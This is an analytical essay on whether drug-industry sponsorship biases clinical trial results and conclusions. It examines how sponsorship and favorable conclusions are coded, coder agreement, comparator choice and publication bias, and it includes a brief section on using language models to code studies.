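In both editions, the reviewers wrote that sponsorship by the manufacturer "leads to" more favorable results and conclusions than sponsorship by other sources. This is a causal claim based on observational data, so it is open to the same doubt as Davidson's table, that companies may be picking promising drugs.

The team's best evidence that sponsorship causes favorable findings comes from a much smaller comparison, which leaves out unsponsored studies. When a trial tests one company's drug against another's, either the maker of the tested drug or the maker of the comparator may pay for it. In the 2012 review, three papers covering 151 drug studies compared these two kinds of trial. Trials paid for by the maker of the tested drug had results in that drug's favor 4.64 times as often (2.08 to 10.32) as trials paid for by the comparator's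 maker, and conclusions in its favor 5.90 times as often (2.79 to 12.49).

These ratios are much larger than 1.24 and 1.31, but the risk ratio can also go much higher here, because at most 22% of the trials paid for by the comparator's maker can have favored the tested drug. The sponsors in both groups also have a stake in the outcome, so the ratio combines two opposing influences.

This comparison rules out the idea that industry trials look good only because industry has better drugs, since both sponsors are companies and their drugs can't each be better than the other. Drug quality could still explain the results without any distortion if the trials involve different pairs of drugs, because each company may fund only the trials it expects to win. Trials of the same two drugs under both sponsors would exclude that explanation, but there aren't many of them among the 151 studies.

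Sismondo reads the 2017 ratios as causal and argues that a company doesn't need to sway an independent researcher, because it usually made the study itself. Roughly 70 to 75% of what drug companies spend on trials goes to contract research organizations, firms that run trials for hire, and the companies often also control the analysis and the writing. This makes influence plausible, but the companies also choose which drugs to test, which could affect the ratios too.

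Lundh seems to have become more cautious. He co-wrote a later conference abstract with Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, which cites the 2017 review and warns that such comparisons often involve trials that differ in more than their funding.

### Pooled reviews since 2017

Cochrane has not published a further update, but researchers have since pooled similar evidence with tighter comparisons. In 2019 Cochrane published *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews*, which covers systematic reviews instead of trials. Here a conflict of interest means that a drug or device company funded the review or had financial ties to its authors. Ten studies with about 1,000 systematic reviews qualified. Reviews with conflicts had favorable conclusions 1.98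 times as often as reviews without them (1.26 to 3.11, from seven studies of 411 reviews). But their results were not favorable more often, with a ratio of 0.84 (0.62 to 1.14) from a single study of 124 reviews.

Two of the ten studies used a matched design, pairing otherwise similar reviews, and also found more favorable conclusions in the reviews with conflicts of interest. Two reviews of the same drug draw on much the same trials, so the drug's quality can't explain why one is more favorable. This is probably the cleanest evidence that financial ties are associated with different interpretations of the same data. The finding about results is weaker, and *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* conflicts with it. In that sample, meta-analyses with industry sponsorship or payments to authors were more likely to find favorable results.

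For trials, the most important newer work compares effect sizes within meta-analyses. Trials in the same meta-analysis address roughly the same treatment and disease, so researchers can divide the odds ratio of the commercially funded trials by that of the others, then pool these "ratios of odds ratios" over many meta-analyses. A value below 1 means that the commercial trials found larger benefits. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, did this for eight studies covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. The pooled value was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.06), so they found no clear difference.

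The 2023 finding is consistent with the risk ratio of 1.27 for efficacy results, because the Cochrane review measured how often results were favorable, while the 2023 review measured how large the benefit was among trials of similar treatments. Commercial trials could get favorable results more often because they are larger or because companies choose different questions, and neither would show up in the 2023 comparison. But the finding makes it hard to argue that company funding by itself inflates the measured effect by much.

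A planned subgroup analysis also split the studies by what they measured. Those that looked only at who paid gave 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). Those that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), or benefits about 12% larger. The p-value for the difference between the groups was 0.02. This fits Sismondo's emphasis on control better than a theory about money alone, but it rests on a subgroup of only eight studies, and the review calls for confirmation.

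The conference abstract with Lundh describes a larger database for that purpose, with 4,936 trials in 554 meta-analyses. A preliminary analysis of the largest contributing study gave 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), a small exaggeration in commercially funded trials. The database also has a large gap, because 35% of its trials don't report who funded them.

The simple comparison can be fragile within a single field. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of the others had a positive primary outcome, a risk ratio of 1.27, the same as Cochrane's. The shares were 85% and 71% among trials with an active comparator, and 89% and 80% among those with a placebo or no comparator. Neither difference was statistically significant, partly because the groups were smaller. But the gaps also shrank, so some of the original 1.27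 came from the mix of comparators. In cardiovascular trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01, but only 12% of those trials had no industry funding, too few to detect a modest difference.

Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, goes further and argues that researchers should abandon the notion of funding bias. The argument starts from Cochrane's definition of bias and uses a case study in which one can't simply assume that industry-funded studies found something different from the rest. A case study can show that funding doesn't always change results, which few people would dispute, but not that the average difference is zero. The near-null pooled value from 2023 is better support for abandoning the notion, though the subgroup on funder influence counts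 against doing so.

A more practical criticism, from Absolutely Maybe, a blog hosted by the publisher PLOS, is that the 2017 review doesn't define sponsorship precisely or separate amounts or types of support. A company that runs the whole trial and one that pays for part of it both count as sponsors. If a sponsor's influence depends on its control over the trial, as the 2023 subgroups suggest, grouping them together would pull the pooled ratio toward 1.

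The 2017 ratio is still the standard reference. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites the ratio of 1.34 for conclusions and describes it as an association.

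## Coding the sponsor and the conclusion

Every pooled ratio depends on how researchers code who paid for each study and whom its conclusion favors. Researchers have used quite different rules for both.

### What counts as a sponsor

Of the 30 papers in the BMJ review of 2003, 11 mention industry funding without defining it. The others counted a study as sponsored if it had one or more of these links to a company:

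- a grant or other payment for the study
- an author who worked for the company
- free drugs, placebos or other study materials
- statistical analysis by the company
- an author who held the company's stock or options
- the company's address as the address for correspondence

Each paper used its own selection from this list. Suppose a university team gets free pills from the manufacturer and pays for everything else itself. Under Davidson's rule the trial is unsponsored, but Yaphe and colleagues would have called it sponsored because they counted study materials.

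*Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* counts authorship, grants and major help such as statistical analysis as industry support, but not supplying references or unpublished trial reports. That exclusion is debatable, since a company can choose which reports to supply. Two of the ten industry-supported meta-analyses in the paper's sample included only studies that the supporting company had provided.

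The list of possible links keeps growing. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomized trials, asks authors to disclose speaking fees, advisory board seats and patents as well as grants, salaries and stock. Speaking fees, board seats and patents are ties to a person rather than payments for a study. A company that once paid an author for a lecture may have had no say in the trial, so counting such ties as sponsorship would group it with companies that ran the entire trial.

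The size of the "sponsored" group depends on how sponsorship is defined. Of the 600 trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 303 (51%) were funded only by industry, 354 (59%) had at least one author from industry, and 409 (68%) had some industry funding. The definition can also determine whether there is an association. Among 81 economic analyses of targeted cancer drugs, company-funded analyses reached favorable cost estimates more often than the others (28 of 34 against 21 of 47), but analyses with an author from the manufacturer did not differ from the rest.

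The coder also needs to know what the sponsor sells. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* covers 31 reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Sweetener makers paid for four, and all four concluded in favor of the drinks. The sugar and water industries, which compete with sweeteners, paid for another four, and none of those favored the drinks. Of the remaining 23 reviews, 15 favored the drinks. A coder who entered "industry" for all eight would compare 4 of 8 with 15 of 23 and get a risk ratio of 0.77, as if industry money made reviews less favorable.

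Drug studies have a milder version of this problem when the coder records only whether the new drug won, as in Davidson's table. Of the ten industry-supported meta-analyses in the 2008 sample, four recommended the new drug without reservations, and in all four the supporting company sold that drug but not the comparison drug. That was the company's position in only three of the other six, so in the remaining three a recommendation of the new drug wouldn't clearly have served the sponsor.

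### Mixed funding

Many studies have both a company and a public or charitable funder. Kjaergard and Als-Nielsen (2002), in *Association between competing interests and authors' conclusions*, put these studies in their own category. They graded the conclusions of 159 randomized trials that the BMJ published between January 1997 and June 2001. They chose the BMJ because it required authors to declare their funding and other interests. Companies alone had funded 27 trials, and companies and nonprofit bodies together had funded 19. Another 19 involved personal, academic or political interests, and 94 involved no competing interests.

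Reviewers have since converted the grades into the percentage of trials whose conclusions favored the new treatment. The figures were 93% for trials with only company funding and 68% for trials with no competing interests (P = .009). Counting the 19 co-funded trials as company-funded changes the comparison to 72% against 68% (P = .55) and lowers the risk ratio from 1.36 to 1.05. Whether the paper shows a statistically significant difference therefore depends on how the coder classifies those 19 trials.

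I would not lean on the 72%, though.

The 72% figure implies that only about 8 of the 19 co-funded trials (42%) were favorable, a smaller share than among the trials with no competing interests. The paper's mean scores point the other way. On its six-point scale, the company-only trials averaged 0.48 points above the trials with no competing interests and 0.30 above the co-funded trials, so the co-funded trials averaged 0.18 points above those with no competing interests. The reported P value of .55 doesn't quite fit either, since a standard test on 33 of 46 against 64 of 94 gives about .66. Counting all 65 trials with any competing interest, including personal and political ones, would also give 72% (47 of 65), with a P value of .57, which is closer to the reported one. Whichever trials the 72% covers, the mean scores support the weaker point that the co-funded trials were closer to the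 trials with no competing interests than to the company-only trials.

Other samples mostly put co-funded studies in between as well:

| Sample | Company funding only | Mixed funding | No company funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trials in five medical journals, 1999–2000 (new treatment favored) | 30 of 44 (68%) | 16 of 22 (73%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| 370 drug trials (new drug recommended as treatment of choice) | 51% | 35% | 16% |
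| Most cited trials, 2019–2022 (sponsor favored) | 279 of 303 (92%) | 85 of 106 (80%) | no comparison possible |

The second row comes from *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (2003), by Als-Nielsen, Kjaergard and two colleagues. The third row has an empty cell because every trial in that comparison received some company funding.

The first row is the exception, but its groups are small and the differences could easily be due to chance. Where co-funded trials fall between the other two groups, counting them in either one pulls the ratio toward 1, so a paper measuring the effect of full company control should keep them in a separate category.

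### Studies that name no funder

Coders can't classify a study by sponsor if its funding source isn't reported. Davidson grouped such trials with the unsponsored ones. Rochon and colleagues, who collected drug trials from three journals between 1990 and 1992, found 16 with government or foundation money and 59 with no source listed. If those were combined, nearly four fifths of the "unsponsored" trials would have unknown funders.

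Of the 39 meta-analyses in the 2008 paper, 11 did not declare their support, so the researchers took the unusual step of asking the authors. Four replied that they'd had no outside support, four that nonprofit organizations had funded them, and three did not answer. The researchers then added the eight to the group without industry support and, as a worst case, the three to the industry group. The median quality scores changed little. On a scale from 0 to 7, the median fell from 6 to 5 without industry support and from 2.5 to 2 with it.

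If those replies were honest, industry had supported at most 3 of the 11. Authors with something to hide are probably the least likely to answer, so it is sensible to code studies whose authors didn't reply as industry-supported.

The 370 drug trials suggest a larger hidden share of company funding. Trials that didn't report their funding recommended the new drug in 30% of cases, compared with 16% for nonprofit trials and 51% for company trials. If the undeclared trials were a mixture of those two kinds, about 40% of them would have been company trials, because 0.4 × 51% + 0.6 × 16% = 30%. This estimate is rough because trials that omit their funding may differ in other ways.

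A paper on reviews of breast cancer screening has the same pattern with authors' financial interests. In *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening*, 6 of 8 conclusions were favorable to screening when the corresponding author declared a financial interest, 9 of 19 when there was no statement, and 10 of 32 when the author declared having none. The ratio depends on what happens to the middle group:

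| The 19 conclusions with no statement | Interest | No interest | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6 of 8 | 10 of 32 | 2.4 |
| Counted as no interest | 6 of 8 | 19 of 51 | 2.0 |
| Counted as an interest | 15 of 27 | 10 of 32 | 1.8 |

When the undeclared studies fall between the other two groups, adding them to either one shrinks the ratio. Leaving them out gives the largest ratio but discards a third of the conclusions. Reporting all three ratios is the most honest option.

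Profession mattered about as much as money in that sample. Clinicians reached favorable conclusions in 12 of 19 cases and authors from public health and epidemiology in 13 of 40, a difference that coding only the sponsor would not capture.

Undeclared funding has become rare in prominent research. Only 8 of the 600 most cited trials failed to report their funding. Undeclared funding is still common elsewhere, for example in Nejstgaard and colleagues' database.

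### Scales for conclusions

The other column is harder to fill in, because "favorable" is a judgment about wording. Kjaergard and Als-Nielsen used a scale from an earlier study of myeloma trials. The coder reads the abstract and the summarized conclusion and gives one of six grades:

- 6: the new treatment is highly preferred and should become the standard
- 5: the new treatment is preferred, but with a disclaimer, such as a need for further trials
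- 4: the two are about equal, but the new treatment is a success because of a minor advantage
- 3: the two are about equal, but the new treatment is a disappointment because the control had a minor advantage
- 2: the control is preferred, though the new treatment may be promising in some circumstances
- 1: the control is highly preferred and should be the standard

Grades 4 to 6 favor the new treatment. There is no neutral grade, so a coder has to decide which way a tie leans.

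Other papers use a yes-or-no question, but their criteria for a yes differ widely. Here is how some of those criteria would apply to an invented conclusion: "The new drug relieved pain about as well as the standard drug, with slightly fewer side effects. Larger trials are needed."

| Rule | Code for this conclusion |
|---|---|
| Six-point scale, 4 or more is favorable | Favorable (4, perhaps 5) |
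| Recommended as the treatment of choice (370 drug trials) | Not favorable |
| Recommended without reservations (2008 meta-analyses) | Not favorable |
| Abstract supports what the trial set out to show (most cited trials) | Favorable if the trial aimed to show that the drug is no worse, otherwise probably not |

The last rule also accepts a conclusion that supports the treatment only in a subgroup of patients, and a favorable statement on safety if the trial report has no comment on effectiveness. This leniency probably contributes to the 92%, although nobody has recoded those trials under a stricter rule.

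A strict rule makes favorable conclusions rarer in both groups, so the risk ratio can be larger. Under the six-point scale, shares of 93% and 68% give a risk ratio of 1.4 and an odds ratio of 5.9. Under the treatment-of-choice rule, shares of 51% and 16% give a risk ratio of 3.2 and an odds ratio of 5.5. The two rules were applied to different trials, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

For the 2008 meta-analyses, the strict rule gave 4 of 10 (40%) compared with 4 of 18 (22%), a risk ratio of 1.8. The P value was 0.57 because the outcome was rare and the sample was small. Strict rules make the outcome rarer, so they need larger samples.

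### What to do with neutral conclusions

The two 2003 reviews differ in how they coded Friedberg and colleagues' paper on 44 economic analyses of cancer drugs. Bekelman, Li and Gross counted 12 of the 20 sponsored studies and 10 of the 24 unsponsored ones as favorable. The BMJ review counted 19 of the 20 and 15 of the 24 as favorable.

Both reviews cover the same studies, so the extra seven sponsored and five unsponsored studies counted as favorable must come from how they were coded. They are almost certainly the studies with neutral conclusions, which the first review coded as not favorable and the second as favorable. The BMJ review's "favorable" would then mean "not unfavorable". A third option is to drop the neutral studies.

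| Neutral conclusions | Sponsored, favorable | Unsponsored, favorable | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as not favorable | 12 of 20 | 10 of 24 | 1.44 | 2.1 |
| Counted as favorable | 19 of 20 | 15 of 24 | 1.52 | 11.4 |
| Left out | 12 of 13 | 10 of 19 | 1.75 | 10.8 |

The odds ratio rises from 2.1 in the first row to 11.4 in the second, while the risk ratio hardly changes, because the second row has only one unfavorable sponsored study. The confidence interval for 2.1 runs from 0.6 to 7.0, so the association in that row is not significant. The interval for 11.4 runs from 1.3 to 100, so that association is significant, but its size is very uncertain.

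The recoding also changes the pooled odds ratio. With the BMJ review's counts, the five drug-company papers that both reviews include gave an odds ratio of 4.0. Replacing only Friedberg's counts lowers it to 3.6, a difference due to twelve neutral studies out of 744. The new figure happens to match the 3.60 that Bekelman, Li and Gross published for their pool, which has three more papers. Their 3.60 therefore doesn't imply that those three papers had lower odds ratios than these five, as it would if both reviews had used the same counts.

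Either rule can be right, because a neutral conclusion suits a company that fears a finding of harm but not one that hopes to show a benefit. For this reason, the sweetener paper coded "the evidence is inconclusive" as favorable to the drinks.

But the same paper treated the middle category in the opposite way when it coded results. A review with mixed results counted as unfavorable, on the grounds that an effect in one part of the population is enough to matter for public health. The consequences are large:

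| Outcome | Sweetener-funded reviews | Reviews without industry funding | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results | 3 of 4 | 1 of 23 | 17.25 |
| Favorable conclusions | 4 of 4 | 15 of 23 | 1.5 |

At least 14 of the 23 reviews without industry funding must have had unfavorable results and a favorable conclusion. In other settings, this mismatch is a warning sign of spin. Here the coding rules alone can produce it, since they code mixed results as unfavorable and an inconclusive verdict as favorable. The risk ratio of 17.25 is also unreliable because it is based on only four sponsored reviews.

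### Results and conclusions again

Soon after Kjaergard and Als-Nielsen's paper appeared, a response on the BMJ's site, *Separating results and conclusions* (2002), argued that they had missed an opportunity to separate the two. Company-funded authors might draw overly positive conclusions from ordinary results, or their trials might produce more positive results. A single grade for the conclusion can't distinguish between these explanations.

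The paper on 370 drug trials partly answers this. It took trials from 25 Cochrane reviews, measured how well each drug worked by the review's main outcome, and adjusted for that and for side effects. Company-funded trials still had 5.3 times the odds of recommending the new drug (confidence interval 2.0 to 14.4) compared with nonprofit-funded trials. This suggests that the difference came from how authors interpreted their results, although an author may have based the recommendation on a different outcome from the one Cochrane chose.

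It also seems to conflict with the 2017 Cochrane figures, where the ratio for conclusions was barely above the ratio for results. Different scales for coding conclusions could explain part of the conflict. On a lenient scale, the coded conclusion mostly follows the result, because authors rarely call a successful drug a failure. Authors have more discretion over whether to recommend a drug as the treatment of choice, so a sponsor's influence on wording would show up there first.

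### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people who code the same studies will sometimes disagree, and the percentage of agreement flatters them because some of it happens by luck. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two coders each read the same 100 studies:

| | Coder B: favorable | Coder B: not favorable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: favorable | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Coder A: not favorable | 10 | 20 | 30 |
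| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 studies. Each coder calls 70% of studies favorable, so if they had assigned their codes at random they would both have said "favorable" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both "not favorable" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Chance agreement is therefore 58%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

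For the same rate of agreement, kappa is lower when more of the studies are in one category. If both coders had agreed on 85 favorable and 5 unfavorable studies and disagreed on the other 10, their agreement would rise to 90%, but chance agreement would be 82% and kappa only 0.44. Sponsored studies are often 90% favorable, so coders in this field can have a mediocre kappa even when they disagree on few studies.

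A shared written scale doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, 17 judges used one grading system on twelve questions, and their kappas for the quality of the evidence ranged from 0 to 0.82, though grading medical evidence is a different task from coding a conclusion.

Kjaergard and Als-Nielsen report a high intraclass correlation between their two coders, 0.89 (0.85 to 0.92). This statistic is a relative of kappa for numerical scales, and it penalizes a disagreement between grades 1 and 6 much more than one between 4 and 5. It therefore gives little weight to a disagreement between 3 and 4, even though that difference decides whether a trial counts as favorable.

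Many papers settle coding disagreements by discussion or a third reader and do not report how often the coders agreed. The 2008 meta-analysis paper is one of them. Consensus is a reasonable way to get one code per study, but without a measure of agreement, readers cannot tell whether the coders differed on two studies or twenty.

Coding by consensus doesn't prevent errors either. In the sweetener paper, the 31 reviews include 19 favorable conclusions when sorted by sponsor, but 22 when sorted by their authors' financial ties (18 of 22 with ties, 4 of 9 without). The paper reports a risk ratio of 7.36 for the second comparison, but the counts give 1.84, and with 4 of 9 in the comparison group no risk ratio could exceed 2.25.

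### Random errors and leaning coders

Whether coding errors matter depends on their pattern. Suppose that 80% of sponsored and 60% of unsponsored studies are truly favorable, and that the coders get each study right 90% of the time, whoever funded it. They correctly code nine tenths of the favorable studies as favorable and wrongly add one tenth of the others:

- sponsored: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%
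- unsponsored: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%

The risk ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.28 and the odds ratio from 2.7 to 2.1. These errors shrink a real difference but don't create one. If the error rate is known, reviewers can reverse the calculation to estimate the true ratios.

Now suppose there are 100 sponsored and 100 unsponsored studies, and 60 in each group are favorable. The coders know who funded each study and expect sponsored studies to favor the sponsor. They misread 8 of the 40 unfavorable sponsored studies as favorable, and 6 of the 60 favorable unsponsored studies as unfavorable. The table now has 68 favorable sponsored studies and 54 favorable unsponsored ones, a risk ratio of 1.26 with a P value of about .04. Coding errors alone have produced almost exactly the ratio that Cochrane found for efficacy results.

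These coders classified 186 of 200 studies correctly, or 93%, compared with 90% in the first case. If both coders are biased in the same direction, their kappa can be perfect too, so high accuracy and agreement don't rule out bias. Coders who distrust company prose and grade it harshly would have the opposite bias, which would hide a real effect.

### Coding blind to the sponsor

The remedy is to hide the funder from the person who grades the conclusion. One coder records the funding, and another grades a copy of the text without the authors' names, affiliations and acknowledgments. Of the 11 papers on conclusions that Bekelman, Li and Gross found, seven did this. In the other four, the grader's bias could have contributed to the result.

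Kjaergard and Als-Nielsen both graded the conclusions, but only one of them knew the funding, and they reached consensus before the analysis. The correlation of 0.89 between their grades suggests that knowing the funder made little difference, but a modest bias is still possible because only 27 of the 159 trials had purely company funding. If the coder who knew the funding had graded those 27 trials half a point higher, which is the size of the effect they reported, the correlation would barely have dropped. Results based only on the blinded coder's grades would have settled this.

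Blinding coders isn't always possible. The 2008 paper's coders knew which reviews they were reading because Cochrane reviews have a distinctive layout. The paper cites earlier work which found that blinding has little effect on assessments of meta-analyses. A drug's name can also reveal the sponsor, especially if only one company makes it.

Ideally, the person who searches for a study's funders also wouldn't know what the study concluded. For the sweetener paper, two assessors searched databases, other articles and authors' CVs for undisclosed ties, and stopped once they found one. They also coded the conclusions. An assessor who already knows that a review praised the drinks might search a little longer for a tie to the industry.

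### Language models as coders

A language model could code the sponsor and conclusion of thousands of studies, which would ease some of the problems above. A script can remove the names and acknowledgments before the model reads each conclusion, and one model can apply the same written rule to every study. But removing the names doesn't guarantee blind coding, because the model may still identify a well-known paper and its sponsor from its training data.

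The arithmetic for leaning coders also applies to models, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough. The check has to compare the model with human coders separately for sponsored and unsponsored studies, and separately for favorable and unfavorable ones. This takes a lot of hand-coding. If 90 of 100 hand-coded sponsored studies are favorable, only ten remain for checking whether the model codes unfavorable studies as favorable. A model that does so one time in five would make about two such errors in those ten, and there is an 11% chance that it would make none. Adding more unfavorable studies to the hand-coded sample would give a much better test.

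Coding with a model also allows a check that hardly works with people, because they remember what they have read. The researcher can submit each conclusion in two separate sessions, naming a company as the funder in one and a public agency in the other, and count how often the code changes.

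## Whether sponsored and unsponsored studies are comparable

Even a perfectly coded set of studies yields only an association: sponsored studies favor the sponsor's product more often than others do. The claim that sponsorship biases conclusions needs three more premises:

- Sponsored and unsponsored studies tested treatments that were about equally likely to work.
- They compared those treatments with equally strong alternatives.
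- The published studies are a fair sample of the ones that each group carried out.

If all of these conditions hold, sponsored and unsponsored studies should have reached favorable conclusions about equally often. The excess of favorable conclusions among sponsored studies must then come from what the sponsor did to the data or from how the authors described it.

Sponsored and unsponsored studies may not be comparable. Companies may fund products that are more likely to do well, choose weaker comparators, or leave their unfavorable studies unpublished. Sponsored authors may also describe the same data more favorably, but this isn't really a rival explanation, because it is the narrowest form of the claim that sponsorship influences conclusions.

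Some of these explanations should also worry doctors more than others. A company that funds only promising drugs doesn't mislead anyone, but weak comparators and missing studies will mislead even doctors who have learned to discount enthusiastic conclusions.

### Likelier winners

The average late-stage trial costs $35 million, according to *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), and few companies will spend that much to test a drug they expect to do worse than its comparator.

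Company trials could be favorable more often simply because companies are better at picking drugs to test. Suppose a trial comes out favorable 85% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If 70% of the drugs in unsponsored trials work, 61% of those trials will be favorable, as in Davidson's table. If 95% of the drugs in sponsored trials work, 81% will be. The risk ratio is 1.33, almost the same as Cochrane's 1.34 for conclusions, even though every trial in the example is honest. An advantage of 95% over 70% is large but not absurd, since many company trials test drugs that regulators have already approved.

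One way to test this explanation is to measure how well the drug worked in each trial and compare the conclusions of trials with similar effects. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* did this for the 370 drug trials. The trials came from 25 Cochrane reviews, selected from a random sample of 167. Each of the 25 contained a meta-analysis with a yes-or-no outcome and at least five fully published trials, including at least one that had properly concealed the allocation of patients and at least one that had not.

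Sponsored and unsponsored trials are more comparable when they come from the same meta-analysis. Reviewers set rules about patients, treatments and comparisons before they include a trial, so the trials in one meta-analysis address roughly the same question. Two trials from the same journal and year may differ in all three.

Authors recommended the new drug in 51% of trials with company funding alone and 16% of those with nonprofit funding, an odds ratio of 5.5. A logistic regression then estimated how the odds of a recommendation varied with funding, holding fixed the treatment effect, side effects, methodological quality (including double blinding), type of control, sample size, publication year and place of publication. The adjusted odds ratio was 5.3. Besides funding, only treatment effect and double blinding significantly predicted the recommendation.

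If sponsored studies reached favorable conclusions more often because sponsors tested treatments that were more likely to win, adjusting for the treatment effect should have shrunk the odds ratio a lot, but it barely changed. This is good evidence against that explanation, but not as strong as it seems, because adjusting can raise an odds ratio even without confounding, which could have hidden some of the shrinkage.

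For example, suppose half the trials in each funding group found a large benefit and half a small one, so companies have no advantage in picking drugs. Authors with nonprofit funding recommend the drug in 10% of the small-benefit trials and 50% of the large-benefit ones, and company funding multiplies the odds by 5.3 in both cases. Overall, authors then recommend the drug in 30% of nonprofit trials and 61% of company trials, an odds ratio of 3.6. Adjusting for the benefit would raise the ratio to 5.3. But in the real data the ratio fell slightly, so the adjustment probably did remove some advantage that company trials had, though the two ratios alone aren't enough to tell how much.

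Adjusting for a small trial's estimate of its drug's effect also removes only part of the true difference between drugs, because the estimate has a lot of error. The abstract's list of adjustments doesn't include which meta-analysis a trial came from, so a company trial of a very good drug may still be compared with a nonprofit trial of a different, mediocre one. Drawing trials from meta-analyses helps most when trials are compared only within the same meta-analysis, just as the Mantel-Haenszel method compares studies only within the same paper.

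Bhandari, Busse and colleagues (2004), in *Association between industry funding and statistically significant pro-industry findings*, adjusted for less. They examined 332 randomized trials published in eight surgical and five medical journals between January 1999 and June 2001. The odds of a statistically significant result in favor of the new industry product were 1.9 times as high with industry funding, and 1.8 times (1.1 to 3.0) after adjustment for study quality, sample size and type of treatment. They wrote that adjusting for quality and size "further strengthened the results", but the ratio fell slightly.

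The odds ratio of 1.8 shows that differences in quality or sample size don't account for the association between industry funding and favorable results in these journals. It provides little evidence on whether companies fund trials of treatments that are more likely to work, because the regression has no separate measure of how well each treatment was expected to work, and the trials range from drugs to orthopedic surgery and physiotherapy. The odds ratio was 8.0 for surgical trials and 1.6 for drug trials, but only 16 of the 87 surgical trials declared industry funding, and the confidence interval for the surgical estimate runs from 1.1 to 53.2.

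Bhandari's team coded results and Als-Nielsen's team coded recommendations, but the two teams also compared different groups of trials, so the gap between 1.8 and 5.3 doesn't by itself show that sponsorship affects wording more than data. Als-Nielsen's team got 5.3 by comparing trials funded only by companies with trials funded only by nonprofits. Bhandari's team seems to have compared trials that declared industry money with all the rest, including those that declared no funding source.

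### Weaker comparators

A trial's result depends as much on the comparison treatment as on the new one. Djulbegovic, Lacevic and colleagues (2000), in *The uncertainty principle and industry-sponsored research*, studied this in 136 randomized trials in multiple myeloma. Under the uncertainty principle, researchers should start a trial only if they are substantially unsure which treatment is better. If they follow it, new treatments should win about half the time. New treatments won in 53% of the trials funded by governments or other nonprofits and in 74% of the 35 trials funded by companies.

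Control patients got a placebo or no treatment in 60% of the company-funded trials and 21% of the others. Djulbegovic told CancerNetwork, a news site for cancer doctors, that the industry studies were equal or better on every quality criterion but were more biased because they more often used an inferior control.

The comparators could explain the entire gap. Suppose new treatments beat a placebo or no treatment at one rate and beat an active treatment at another, whoever pays. The figures above then determine both rates, about 96% and 42%:

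- company-funded trials: 0.60 × 96% + 0.40 × 42% = 74%
- other trials: 0.21 × 96% + 0.79 × 42% = 53%

A rate of 42% against active treatments is believable, but 96% against a placebo or no treatment would mean that nearly every new myeloma treatment worked. The choice of comparator probably explains much of the gap, with something else explaining the rest.

Counting placebos is a crude way to find weak comparators. A placebo is the right control when no accepted treatment exists, and for antidepressants the US Food and Drug Administration recommends trials against both a placebo and the current standard treatment. Counting placebos also misses trials that give the comparison drug at too low a dose. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their 21-point quality index may miss inappropriate placebos and underdosed controls, and Cochrane's risk-of-bias questions have the same limitation.

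Als-Nielsen's team adjusted for the type of control and found that it didn't predict whether a trial recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice. This doesn't rule out a biased choice of comparators in the myeloma trials, because the two papers use different outcomes. A new treatment that beats a placebo counts as the winner in the myeloma paper, but beating a placebo is a poor reason to call a drug the treatment of choice, so authors may do that mainly when the drug has beaten another active treatment.

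### Unpublished trials

Suppose that companies and universities each run 100 trials, and 60 in each group turn out favorable. The universities publish everything, but the companies leave 20 of their 40 unfavorable trials unpublished. Of the published trials, 60 of 80 company trials (75%) and 60 of 100 university trials (60%) are then favorable, a risk ratio of 1.25. A careful reader of all 180 papers would find nothing wrong with any of them. If the universities had also withheld half of their unfavorable trials, the ratio would be 1, so the bias in this example comes from the difference in how often the two groups withhold unfavorable results.

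Measuring this requires unpublished trials, and Oostrom, an economist, had some from two large meta-analyses of psychiatric drugs, one of 21 antidepressants and one of 14 antipsychotics. Both were meant to include every available double-blind trial, and the antidepressant one used unpublished reports obtained from regulators and companies.

Oostrom compared how the same drug performed with and without funding from its maker, in trials that tested exactly the same set of drugs. Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them, compared with one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole data set, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial, an increase of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35. It was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective drug in its trial,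 on a base of 39%.

Comparing trials of the same pair of drugs rules out a better drug or a worse comparison drug as the explanation for the difference. Oostrom found that companies do test more effective drugs and choose worse comparison drugs, which inflates the ordinary ratio, but a sponsorship effect remains when the drugs are the same. Trials of the same pair also had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients, whoever funded them, and the patients were similar in age and severity of illness. Adjusting for these features changed little.

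Publication bias accounted for most of the sponsorship effect, which shrank once Oostrom added unpublished trials. Trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug looked better, and this link was weaker for drugs whose makers weren't involved. The sponsorship effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require that trials be registered in advance to be published. Other things changed in those years too, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

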